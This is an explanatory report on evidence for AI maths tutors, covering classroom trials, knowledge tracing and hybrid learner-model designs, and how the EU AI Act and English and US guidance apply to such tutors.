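Other AI tutors have had even less use. Robinson and colleagues studied an AI reading tutor in two high-poverty US districts, where children were meant to have two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Assigning human tutors to encourage the children increased use but did not raise achievement, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary of the study. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), Robinson says this doesn't necessarily mean that AI tutoring doesn't work, because the pupils used it far too little to find out.

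Researchers call this the five-percent problem, after a rule of thumb that only about 5% of pupils use educational software as its makers recommend. It can make an effective tutor appear to have no effect. If a tutor raised scores by 0.3 SD for the 5% of pupils who used it properly and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.015 SD, which almost no trial is large enough to detect.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that can talk and draw on a whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week on the site scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study can't show that Goblins caused the difference, because pupils who choose to practise more are likely to be more motivated.

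Half of the pupils reached two problems a week on Goblins, perhaps because teachers chose and assigned the problems. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, so whether it avoided the five-percent problem depends on how much use a pupil needs to benefit.

### The same software with and without an AI tutor

The second August trial isolated the effect of the tutor much better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee district used NUMI, a maths practice program, in one class period. When each pupil logged in, the program randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI tutor. All pupils had the same videos, problems, feedback and worked solutions. About a week later they took a short test.

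The program also randomly assigned some pupils to a mastery rule, which required them to get three questions in a row right before moving on. The researchers expected the tutor to work better with this rule, because a pupil who just gets the answer from the tutor still has to solve the next question.

Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise, but they answered more accurately. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. These benefits were larger under the mastery rule.

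The gains a week later were small. Among pupils with the mastery rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the question about the first exercise they had practised. The two groups scored about the same on the corresponding question about a topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice session rather than a chance difference in ability. But the result was only marginally significant and was the best of several that the researchers examined. It is encouraging for a single lesson but needs repeating.

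NUMI's mastery rule also shows why a learner model should not treat three right answers in a row as proof of mastery. The rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but on its own it brought no clear gain on a test a week later. In the first exercise, pupils with the rule completed 4.6 more questions on average but got only 1.2 more right, so many of them may have kept trying until they had a lucky run.

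### When the AI is taken away

Bastani and colleagues found an even larger gap between practice and learning in a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, a second with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and a third without AI. Compared with the group without AI, students did 48% better in practice with ordinary GPT-4 and 127% better with the version that gave hints.

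All the students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% worse than those who had never had it. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, attributes this to students asking for answers and copying them. The guarded version largely prevented the harm, but its users scored no better on the exam than students without AI, even though they had done more than twice as well during practice.

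Right answers that pupils give with an AI's help are as poor a sign of mastery as those they reach by clicking through hints. A tutor should therefore estimate mastery mainly from questions that pupils answer without help.

The pattern is common in the wider research. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), the March edition of the Stanford review, found that AI tools clearly improved performance in maths practice, programming and writing while students had access to them, but results were mixed when students worked without them. Tools that guided students through the reasoning looked more promising than general chatbots. The review based these conclusions on only 20 papers, many of them studies of adults or experiments as short as 20 minutes, and none measured effects on pupils in US schools.

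Some studies have found larger benefits. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which two sessions a week in school with Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor, raised scores by about 0.36 SD. They also cite a Harvard experiment in which undergraduates learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, though the test came immediately afterwards. In both cases the tutoring was scheduled, so students did not have to seek it out, which may be why they used it.

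Access to an AI tutor can also harm older students' results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US university. In sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. In contrast, *AIEd Research Weekly Update #5* (AI in Education Knowledge Base, 2026) reports that AI tools built by instructors raised scores on supervised exams across 19 universities. The tutor in the trial may have replaced work students would otherwise have done, which is a smaller risk in a supervised school lesson.

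### Comparisons with human tutors

Google and Eedi, the maths platform whose data several of the knowledge tracing studies used, compared AI with human tutors in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, the platform opened a text chat. It randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model, whose messages an expert tutor checked before the pupil saw them. In both cases, pupils believed they were talking to a human.

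*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of the AI tutor LearnLM with 165 pupils. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages and approved 76% of them with little or no change. Pupils then solved 66% of new problems on the next topic after a LearnLM session, compared with 61% after a session with a human tutor. That gap is small for a trial of this size, so the safest conclusion is that the supervised AI did about as well as the human tutors.

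This trial is good evidence for supervised tutoring, but it provides little evidence about an LLM tutor working alone. An expert rewrote or corrected about a quarter of the messages, and nobody knows what pupils would have learned from the original versions. Eedi's diagnostic question had also identified the misconception before the chat began, so the trial did not test whether the language model could find it.

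AI can also help by advising human tutors. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in which tutors received suggestions from a language model during lessons. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors benefited most.

Cambridge University Press & Assessment's more recent *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) reports that AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The study is probably the one described in 东方财富网's Chinese news report *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026). In that experiment, researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a human tutor or a search engine with its AI features switched off. The students worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Neither the AI nor the human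 tutors gave direct answers.

The researchers analysed 149 students' answers, along with students' ratings of their own effort and stress and of how hard the tasks were. This measures performance during or shortly after tutoring. It is a more direct measure of learning than an expert's opinion of the tutor's replies, but it can't show what the students remembered a week later. The AI seemed to help students keep trying, but it was worse than the human tutors at helping them master the problems. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) also reports that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, which is a criticism of the tutoring rather than a separate finding about learning.

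Human tutoring does not always work either. Oreopoulos and Low report that its average effect in reviews of randomised trials is about 0.3 SD. But Pedro (2026), in *About tutoring*, describes a study by Huffaker and colleagues of a large online tutoring programme that had no positive effects, even though it used one of the best-supported methods in education.

### Whether good teaching needs accurate assessment

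Hooshyar and colleagues' baseline requirement assumes that good teaching needs accurate assessment. The good record of intelligent tutoring systems in trials seems to support this. In a 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, VanLehn compared several kinds of tutoring with no tutoring:

| Kind of tutoring | Average effect |
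|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.79 SD |
| Systems that respond to each step | 0.76 SD |
| Systems that respond only to the final answer | 0.31 SD |

Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) reached a similar result, with a median effect of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations. Most of those evaluations used tests that the researchers or developers had written to match the lessons, and the average effect on these tests was 0.73 SD. On standardised tests it was only 0.13 SD. Khanmigo's 0.06 to 0.08 SD comes from a standardised test, so the fair comparison is with 0.13 SD, and the older systems' lead is much smaller than it would be in a comparison with the overall median.

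These reviews also can't show which part of a tutoring system helps pupils learn. The large gap in VanLehn's table is between systems that check every step and systems that check only the final answer. That gap is evidence for the value of marking each line of working correctly, but much weaker evidence for the value of estimating mastery over weeks, which is the task in Hooshyar and colleagues' experiment.

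Research on human tutors challenges the premise more directly. In *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?* (2004), Chi, Siler and Jeong studied 11 people who each tutored a student on the human circulatory system. The tutors had some idea of how much of the correct account their students knew, but they were much worse at recognising what the students wrongly believed. The students still learned from the sessions.

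Several things could explain why tutoring can help students even when the tutor diagnoses their misconceptions poorly. A student who is asked to explain an idea may notice the mistake without the tutor naming it. A good general explanation may happen to address the misconception. The tutor also finds out within seconds if a hint has failed and can try something else. An LLM tutor that holds a proper conversation could benefit from all of these.

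However, the study doesn't show that assessment is unimportant. The tutors could judge roughly how much of the material a student had understood, which may be enough to decide what to explain next. The students might also have learned more from tutors who understood their mistakes. And the tutors taught one topic face to face, whereas if a program decides what a pupil practises for a whole term, a wrong estimate may go unnoticed for weeks.

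A better test of the premise changes only how a tutor uses its estimates. In the most encouraging example, close to 800 high school students in Taiwan learned Python with the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard, while the program chose problems for the other half according to how they were doing (Barshay, 2026, *The quest to build a better AI tutor*).

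The students with personalised problems did better on the final exam than the other group, according to The Hechinger Report. The researchers equated the difference with six to nine months of schooling, although the course lasted only five months, and the tutor's inventor acknowledged that the conversion was not perfect. The finding that the personalised group did better is more trustworthy than the number of months. It suggests that a program can improve teaching by using estimates of what students know to choose their problems.

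Other trials have found no such benefit. In *Effectiveness of adaptive versus non-adaptive intelligent tutoring systems in early primary mathematics*, Sibley, Berner and Schmalfeldt (2026) gave 132 second-graders one of two versions of a maths program. The versions had the same content, hints and feedback, but only one adjusted the difficulty of the tasks to the child. After 30 minutes there was no significant difference in learning. Half an hour leaves little time for a program to gather enough information about a child or for better-chosen tasks to affect learning, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

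AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #6* (2026) reports a large trial in which adaptive software did no better than ordinary computer-assisted learning. Session length and sample size are less likely to explain this result. Adapting may have added nothing because the program's estimates were poor, because it used good estimates badly, or because the ordinary software already suited most pupils. Comparing adaptive with ordinary software can't distinguish between these explanations.

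Khanmigo's trial is hard to use as evidence on either side because, unusually, the language model did not judge pupils' level or mastery. The district's MAP test placed each pupil at a suitable level in four areas of maths, and Khan Academy's practice system decided when they had mastered a skill. If the gains came mainly from well-chosen practice, as Oreopoulos and Low believe, these assessments may have mattered a great deal.

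### Average gains and individual judgements

A tutor can raise a class's average score while misjudging many of the pupils in it. Suppose two tutors each teach 100 pupils. A pupil improves whenever the tutor judges them correctly, but spends time on the wrong work and falls slightly behind whenever it misjudges them.

| | Judged correctly | Change in their marks | Misjudged | Change in their marks | Average for all 100 |
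|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor C | 90 pupils | +3 | 10 pupils | −2 | +2.5 |
| Tutor D | 50 pupils | +6 | 50 pupils | −1 | +2.5 |

If a trial reported only the average, the tutors would appear equal. Tutor D explains things very well but judges no better than a coin toss, and half of its pupils would have been better off without it. The developers could not learn from the trial that fixing Tutor D's judgement would improve it greatly, while Tutor C needs better explanations.

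Errors could also mainly affect one group, such as pupils learning in a second language. Researchers can check for this by calculating results separately for each group, but they need many more pupils to do it reliably. Oreopoulos and Low found no significant differences between groups in the Khanmigo trial, although they could have detected only large ones.

A trial that finds no gain doesn't show that the tutor's judgements were wrong. Khanmigo could have diagnosed every mistake correctly in the sessions where pupils wrote to it and still had little effect on the average, because pupils sent it nothing in five out of six sessions where they made a mistake.

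Researchers have to check a tutor's judgements one at a time to find out whether they are right. They could save each mastery estimate as the tutor makes it, then give the pupil a few questions on the same skill to answer without help. They could test whether accuracy matters for learning by randomly assigning pupils to two versions of a tutor that write equally good replies but receive estimates of different accuracy, for example from a simple learner model and a more accurate one.

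## Combining a language model with a separate learner model

A hybrid tutor uses a separate learner model to estimate what the pupil knows and a language model to write the replies. Hooshyar and colleagues concluded from their 2025 experiment that responsible tutoring needs a design of this kind. The design is appealing because knowledge tracing models are usually better than language models at keeping track of what a pupil knows. They predict a pupil's answers fairly well and with little computation, but they cannot hold a conversation, so a language model, which converses well, is still needed for the replies. However, the experiment did not include a hybrid tutor, so it gives a reason to try one but does not show that pupils would learn more from it.

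### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose a hybrid tutor is teaching the pupil from the first section, who tried to divide 2x + 4 = 6 by 2 and wrote x + 4 = 3. The tutor's current estimate of the pupil's skill at dividing constants is 60%.

| Step | For this pupil | Possible error | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the line and tag it with a skill | Wrong; dividing a constant | The marker accepts the line, or tags it with another skill | An algebra program; skill tags that developers set in advance |
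| Update the estimate | Falls from 60% to 24% | Falls too far if the pupil only slipped | A rule that requires a second wrong answer before any big decision |
| Pick the next aim | Find out why the 4 did not change | The tutor repeats a whole lesson | A teacher who can see the estimate and overrule the choice |
| Write the reply | "What happened to the 4?" | The reply gives away x + 2 = 3, or ignores the aim | A program that searches the reply for the answer |
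| Check the reply | Send it | The check misses a bad reply or blocks a good one | A teacher who reads a sample of the replies |

BKT computes the new estimate using the slip, guess and learning probabilities used earlier. The rule that picks the aim can be very simple, such as asking for an explanation if the estimate is below 40% and moving on if it is above 95%. The language model then receives the aim, the pupil's line and the correct line, so it has much less to decide than in an ordinary LLM tutor.

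A marking error can do a lot of damage because every later step depends on the mark. If the marker accepts x + 4 = 3, the estimate rises to 88% instead of falling to 24%. If the pupil then makes the same mistake twice more and the tutor marks both lines as wrong, the estimate falls to 54% and then 21%, compared with 13% and 12% without the first error. The learner model recovers from one bad mark after a few answers, but it can't recover if the marker accepts the same mistake every time.

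Tagging errors are harder to notice. If the tutor tags the line as multiplying out brackets, it wrongly lowers the estimate for that skill and leaves the estimate for dividing constants at 60%. The list of skills can also cause errors. If it had only one skill, "solving equations", the pupil's two right steps would partly cancel out the wrong one. Adak and colleagues warn that a wrong or overly coarse list can produce estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

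A hybrid does let teachers correct the estimate of what a pupil knows. A teacher who knows that a pupil had help at home can lower the estimate, or stop the tutor from sending the pupil back a topic. Teachers can't approve every reply for a class of 30, though. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in which an expert tutor checked each of the AI's messages, which few schools could afford. It would be more realistic to let programs check individual replies and ask teachers to approve the larger decisions.

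### Putting the learner's record in the prompt

In the simplest hybrids, the learner model's output goes into the prompt as text, such as "dividing constants: 24%". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes two examples. TutorLLM uses a knowledge tracing model to predict what each student knows and passes this prediction to the language model. TASA adds a profile of the student and a record of past events, and gradually lowers its estimates for skills the student has mastered, to allow for forgetting.

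The survey notes that neither system checks whether a rise in estimated mastery reflects real understanding or just a lucky answer. This is an old problem in knowledge tracing, but it may be worse in a hybrid, because a language model given a high estimate as fact may congratulate the pupil on a skill they lack.

Other hybrids also separate the teaching decision from the wording. Adak and colleagues describe EDF, which has separate stages for evidence about the learner, the teaching decision and the feedback. Developers can then tell whether a bad reply came from a bad decision or bad wording. Adak and colleagues add that this structure doesn't guarantee the right decision at any particular moment.

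Venugopalan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Large Language Models with Tutoring System Intelligence*, connected Llama 3 8B to Lynnette, the equation tutor, to help parents support their children by chat. The prompt from Lynnette contained the current equation, whether the child's last attempt was right, whether the child had used a hint, up to three possible next steps and the earlier chat messages. The model suggested three messages, and the parent could choose one and edit it before sending it, so the parent had the final check on every message.

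The researchers tried seven prompts and read about 50 to 80 replies to each. When the prompt contained only the chat, the model sometimes gave wrong maths advice, and one reply contained a question about whether the problem involved multiplication, decimals or fractions. When the prompt also included the next steps from Lynnette, they saw no wrong maths.

The replies also changed with the child's actions. After a mistake on 6x = 12, if the child had used a hint, the model suggested asking what the child had understood from it. If not, the model suggested requesting one. But the researchers' prompt specified how to respond in each case, so much of the adaptation came from rules they had written. This is a sensible way to build a tutor. The reliance on written rules may also help explain why other models barely changed their replies when Borchers and Shou removed pieces of Lynnette's records.

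Ten parents tried the tool. Six preferred help with the maths to messages of encouragement, and five wanted messages that asked the child to explain their thinking. Six of the nine who commented on length found the messages too long to read while helping. The study did not measure whether the children learned more.

### Feeding a knowledge tracing model into a language model

A percentage in a prompt leaves out most of what a knowledge tracing network has learned about a pupil. *LLM-KT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) passes more of this information to the language model. A language model converts each piece of text in its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. LLM-KT puts placeholders beside each question in the pupil's record and fills them with lists of numbers from two other programs. One is a knowledge tracing network trained on sequences of answers. The other condenses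 the wording of the question, which saves space because a record can contain over 200 questions.

Small networks called adapters convert both lists into a form the language model can use, and LLM-KT adds them together. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 to predict whether the pupil would get the next question right. They tested the full system and versions that each lacked one part. The table shows AUC on ASSISTments data and on Eedi data from a 2020 competition.

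| Version | ASSISTments 2009 | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.887 | 0.829 |
| Without the knowledge tracing network | 0.862 | 0.796 |
| Without the condensed question text | 0.879 | 0.806 |
| Llama 2 fine-tuned on question numbers | 0.839 | 0.789 |

Removing the knowledge tracing network lowered AUC by about 0.03, more than removing the text did. This is good evidence that a language model can predict students' answers better with a knowledge tracing model than without one. The choice of network mattered little. Across four datasets, the system averaged 0.882 with ordinary DKT and 0.888 with a newer network.

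Wang and colleagues' comparison with other knowledge tracing models is less convincing, because they took many of those scores from earlier papers, where the data may have been prepared differently. They list DKT at 0.708 on the 2009 data, although Yeung and Yeung obtained 0.82. On ASSISTments data from 2015, LLM-KT scored 0.936, while most of the other knowledge tracing models they list scored about 0.71 to 0.73. Even Llama 2 without the added networks reached 0.909, so much of that gap probably comes from the data or the test.

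LLM-KT is also slower and more expensive than ordinary knowledge tracing, and Wang and colleagues say it still needs work on questions it has never seen. A teacher can't read or correct the lists of numbers that pass between its parts. The system only predicts answers, so it is unknown whether the same lists would help a language model choose a better hint.

### Tracing knowledge through a conversation

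Ordinary knowledge tracing needs a sequence of right and wrong answers, which a chat does not provide. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used GPT-4o to judge whether the student responded correctly in each exchange and to list the skills involved, using the US Common Core standards for school maths. Knowledge tracing models then used these labels to predict whether the student's next response would be correct.

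The researchers used 153 conversations between students and Khanmigo, and 2,823 from MathDial, in which people tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5. They tested standard knowledge tracing models, a version of DKT that also received the text of the conversation in numerical form, and Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to estimate mastery from the conversation itself. These are the AUC scores:

| Model | Khanmigo | MathDial |
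|---|---|---|
| BKT | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DKT | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DKT with text | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.77 |

On the conversations with real students, BKT and DKT were barely better than guessing. They had to model 164 skills from only 623 labelled exchanges. The language model did better because it could use the meaning of a question and the name of a skill, but its score of 0.66 is still low. It scored higher on MathDial, where the students were simulated and may be easier to predict.

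Errors in GPT-4o's labels also affect these results. It judged the student's final response correctly in 76% of the Khanmigo conversations. In a smaller sample that maths teachers also marked, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 86% for the teachers. The teachers rated its skill labels 3.3 out of 4 on average, but agreed with each other on a rating only 35% of the time, so even experts found it hard to decide which skills an exchange involved.

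One of the researchers' examples shows a problem with the mastery estimates. A student had to find a point that divided a line in the ratio 3 to 1. The student correctly worked out the line's length, but the model's estimate of the student's mastery of dividing a line in a given ratio then fell from 62% to 35%. When the tutor asked how to use the length, the student got the question wrong by dividing it by 3 instead of 4.

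Scarlatos and colleagues count this as a success because the model seems to have recognised that the second question was harder. The prediction was good, but a student does not lose mastery when the tutor asks a harder question. A tutor that stored the 35% as an estimate of knowledge would therefore confuse the student's ability with the question's difficulty.

The method was not yet ready for live tutoring either. GPT-4o labelled each conversation as a whole, so its label for an early response could depend on what the student wrote later. A live tutor would have to label one exchange at a time, which the researchers had not tried because of the cost.

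### Adding educational rules to knowledge tracing

A better learner model would improve any of these designs. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar and colleagues tried to improve DKT by combining a neural network with rules that people can read. The network learns from pupils' answers as usual, but the model also applies the two rules mentioned earlier, which treat a short run of right answers as "mastered" and repeated wrong answers as "not mastered". Training sets the weight of each rule, so a rule can shift a prediction without fully determining it.

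The data came from Opiq, a learning platform that Estonian schools use. They contain 21,471 answers that 167 sixth-graders gave in September 2021, covering 13 maths skills. Opiq gives scores, so the researchers counted the lowest quarter as wrong and the rest as right. They compared the new model with the same kind of network without rules and with plain DKT. The table shows AUC for different amounts of training data and different limits on the length of each pupil's record.

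| Training data | Length of record | With rules | Without rules | Plain DKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | Up to 10 answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| One tenth | Up to 475 answers | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| All | Up to 10 answers | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All | Up to 475 answers | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The model with rules was the most accurate in every case, and with a tenth of the training data it did at least as well as plain DKT did with all of it. That would be very useful to a developer with few pupils. It also made fewer mistakes early in a pupil's work (14% compared with 19% for plain DKT, with the longest records). The test group had only 30 pupils from one platform, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

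It isn't clear that the educational rules caused the improvement. The new model also averages the pupil's past results on the same skill or question and uses this average in its predictions. The version without rules seems to have lacked the average too. Hooshyar and colleagues found that the average had the largest influence on predictions and applied more often than either rule. A running average of past success is useful in any knowledge tracing model, so the study needed to test a version with the average but without the mastery rules.

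Stability improved less than accuracy, since more than a third of the updates still went in the wrong direction. A chart in the paper shows the new model following one pupil's answers much more closely than DKT does. However, the chart doesn't show how the tested model behaved, because the researchers made the rules respond to a single answer and fixed the rules' weights to produce it.

Rules make the predictions easier to explain than those of plain DKT, because a developer can trace how much of a prediction came from the neural network, from the average and from each rule. The researchers found, for example, that the "not mastered" rule applied less often than the "mastered" rule but that predictions were more sensitive to it. However, the network's share of the prediction is still calculated from numbers with no obvious meaning, and the study did not ask teachers whether the explanations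 helped them.

### Whether hybrids help pupils learn

A more accurate estimate can help a pupil only if the language model uses it. In the tests described earlier, some tutors seem not to have used the diagnoses they received. Developers can check for this problem before any pupil uses the tutor, for example by changing the estimate in the prompt from 24% to 90% and seeing whether the reply changes sensibly. Adak and colleagues recommend this kind of test.

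Many subjects also lack the data and skill labels that a learner model needs. Scarlatos and colleagues had to leave out 35 Khanmigo conversations about calculus because the Common Core has no calculus standards. Calculus at least has questions with right answers, whereas in history or essay writing, developers would first have to agree on what the skills are and what counts as using one correctly, which markers often disagree about. For a new course in such a subject, a hybrid's estimates could easily be worse than a teacher's impression.

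Very few studies have tested hybrids with real pupils. Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies of LLM tutoring, including many without a learner model. Only ten measured human learning, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

Of the 2026 trials, the Python course in Taiwan from the previous section comes closest to comparing a hybrid with the same language model alone. All students had the same chatbot, and a randomly chosen half also had problems picked for them individually. The program that picked the problems estimated what a student knew and used the estimate to set the difficulty of the next one (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

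Ordinary BKT would not have worked in this course. Students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of small typing errors, so BKT would have shown no learning. The researchers instead estimated each student's initial performance, the highest level they could reach and how fast they learned. A language model read the student's code and chat messages to estimate how many serious attempts a problem had taken and how useful the conversation had been.

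After each problem, the program gave more weight to the combinations of these three estimates that best fitted what the student had done. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, chose the sequence with the best predicted result and gave the student its first problem. The researchers had tuned the program with data from a pilot course the previous summer, so this hybrid also needed data from past students.

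The personalised group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam, a written test taken without AI. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants, excluding those who dropped out, those flagged for cheating and some whose course was not comparable. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is the best evidence so far that adding a learner model to a chatbot can help students learn, but it doesn't show how accurate the learner model's estimates need to be. The researchers' analysis suggests that the students learned more because they were more engaged, and a much simpler rule, such as setting a harder problem after each quick success, might have kept them just as engaged. The personalised part of the program chose only the problems' difficulty, not the chatbot's hints or explanations. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which pupils used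 the same language model with and without a mastery estimate in its prompt.

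## What laws and education authorities require of AI tutors

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some AI tutors to be accurate, but it sets no minimum score. Authorities in England and the United States ask mainly for privacy, safety and supervision, although the US federal government, in its guidance, now also asks for evidence that pupils learn.

### Which tutors the EU AI Act covers

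The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest duties for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. A product does not become high-risk just because schools use it. Annex III, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists the high-risk uses, and point 3 covers four in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or which one they go to
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
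- assessing what level of education a person should receive or can access
- watching for cheating in tests

A product's classification depends on what its provider, usually its developer, intends it for. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples of products that are and are not high-risk. The examples are not binding, since only the courts can settle what the Act means, but they are the best available guide to three common kinds of product.

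A homework chatbot that keeps no record of the pupil is probably not high-risk. The closest example is a language-learning app that corrects mistakes instantly, which the Commission puts outside point 3 because learners use it by choice and it does not lead to a qualification. That would change if the company sold the chatbot to schools for marking work that counts towards a grade. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a school that used a general chatbot to grade coursework might have to meet them.

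A tutor that sets the next exercise from its own estimate of what a pupil has learned is harder to classify. The Act's wording seems to describe it exactly, since it evaluates learning and uses the result to steer the pupil's work. But in the Commission's examples, the classification depends more on grades than on steering. A learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress after each unit is high-risk because teachers use the reports when they decide grades. A learning companion that adjusts the material and pace for each neurodivergent pupil is not high-risk, because its purpose is neither to determine grades nor to assess learning.

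A tutor that estimates mastery only to choose exercises falls between these examples, because it assesses learning but does not affect grades. The Act's wording favours treating it as high-risk, and a cautious company would assume it is. The AI Accountability Lab had already criticised undefined terms and uncertain scope in the high-risk rules in its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), which focused on the education uses.

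This uncertainty could discourage good design. A hybrid tutor that stores an estimate of each student's mastery is easy to recognise as a system that evaluates learning. An LLM tutor that makes a similar judgement in each reply without recording it is easier to present as just a chatbot, even though its judgements are harder to check and may well be worse.

A tool that recommends a class or level for a student is clearly high-risk, even if a teacher makes the final decision. The Commission's examples include tools that advise educators whether to place a student in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class. However, a tool that only suggests courses to students, based on interests they enter themselves, is not high-risk.

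### The exemption and why profiling removes it

Article 6(3) exempts a product on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. To qualify, it must do one of four limited jobs:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as averaging marks that a pupil already has
- improve work that a person has finished, such as checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording
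- look for unusual patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more severely
- prepare for an assessment, such as suggesting questions that an educator could ask to judge whether a student is ready for a course

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons, according to Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for example to predict their behaviour or performance at work. A mastery estimate for an individual pupil seems to fit this definition well. The Commission even counts it as profiling when a program assigns pupils to schools using their home address and their siblings' schools.

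A tutor with a learner model is therefore high-risk if point 3 covers it, and the company can't avoid the high-risk duties by arguing that its mastery estimates only help a teacher prepare.

### What a high-risk tutor must show

Articles 9 to 15 set the main requirements. They apply to every high-risk use, from tutoring to credit scoring, so they are written in general terms. The last column gives examples of what they could mean for a tutor.

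| Article | Requirement | Possible meaning for a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks, test against measures chosen in advance, and consider effects on under-18s | Test how often the tutor holds back pupils who are ready to move on |
| 10: data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Include pupils who are learning in a second language |
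| 11 and 12: documents and records | Keep technical documents and log events automatically | Save each mastery estimate with the answers behind it |
| 13: information for users | Explain the system's accuracy, limits and proper use | Tell schools how often the tutor accepts wrong answers |
| 14: human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let a teacher correct an estimate or cancel a repeated lesson |
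| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently | Check that a new language model does not change pupils' marks |

The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. A provider has to choose suitable measures, reach a level "appropriate" to the product's purpose and declare the results in its instructions. The lack of a threshold is understandable, because mistakes do less harm when a system picks a hint than when it recommends a class for the year. But it also gives companies a lot of room to choose measures that make their products look good. A company whose tutor used DKT, for example, could declare a high AUC and leave out how often the mastery estimates moved in the wrong direction.

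Providers of high-risk education products also generally check their own compliance, without needing an outside body's approval before selling them. A school should therefore not treat a declaration of conformity as an independent test of the tutor's judgements.

The duty to perform consistently comes closest to requiring reliable assessment. If upgrading the language model shifted a tutor's marks, as happened with essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the company could hardly claim consistent performance unless it corrected the marks. However, the Act does not require a trial to show that pupils learn more with the tutor.

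### When the EU duties apply

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date for the uses in Annex III as 2 December 2027, and National Law Review lists education among those uses.

The transparency rules in Article 50 already cover ordinary chatbots. They have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out, and require a tutor to make clear to pupils that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

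Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into methods that companies can follow. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The standards were running late when the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, which was one of its main reasons for proposing a delay. Companies do not have to use the standards, but once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the duties it covers. Without a listed standard, each company has to make its own case that its tutor's accuracy is appropriate.

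Even finished standards may not give schools a minimum score that tutors must reach. General standards have to suit many kinds of AI, so they are more likely to specify how a company should choose and report its measures.

### England's product safety standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, sets out product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges in England. The standards are guidance rather than law, though they refer to laws on data protection, equality and online safety. They are much more specific than the EU Act about how a tutor should behave.

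Most of the standards concern safety and privacy. Products should block harmful content throughout a conversation, alert the school's safeguarding lead to signs of danger and protect pupils' data. They should also have time limits, avoid flattery and avoid phrases such as "I think" that make the software seem like a person.

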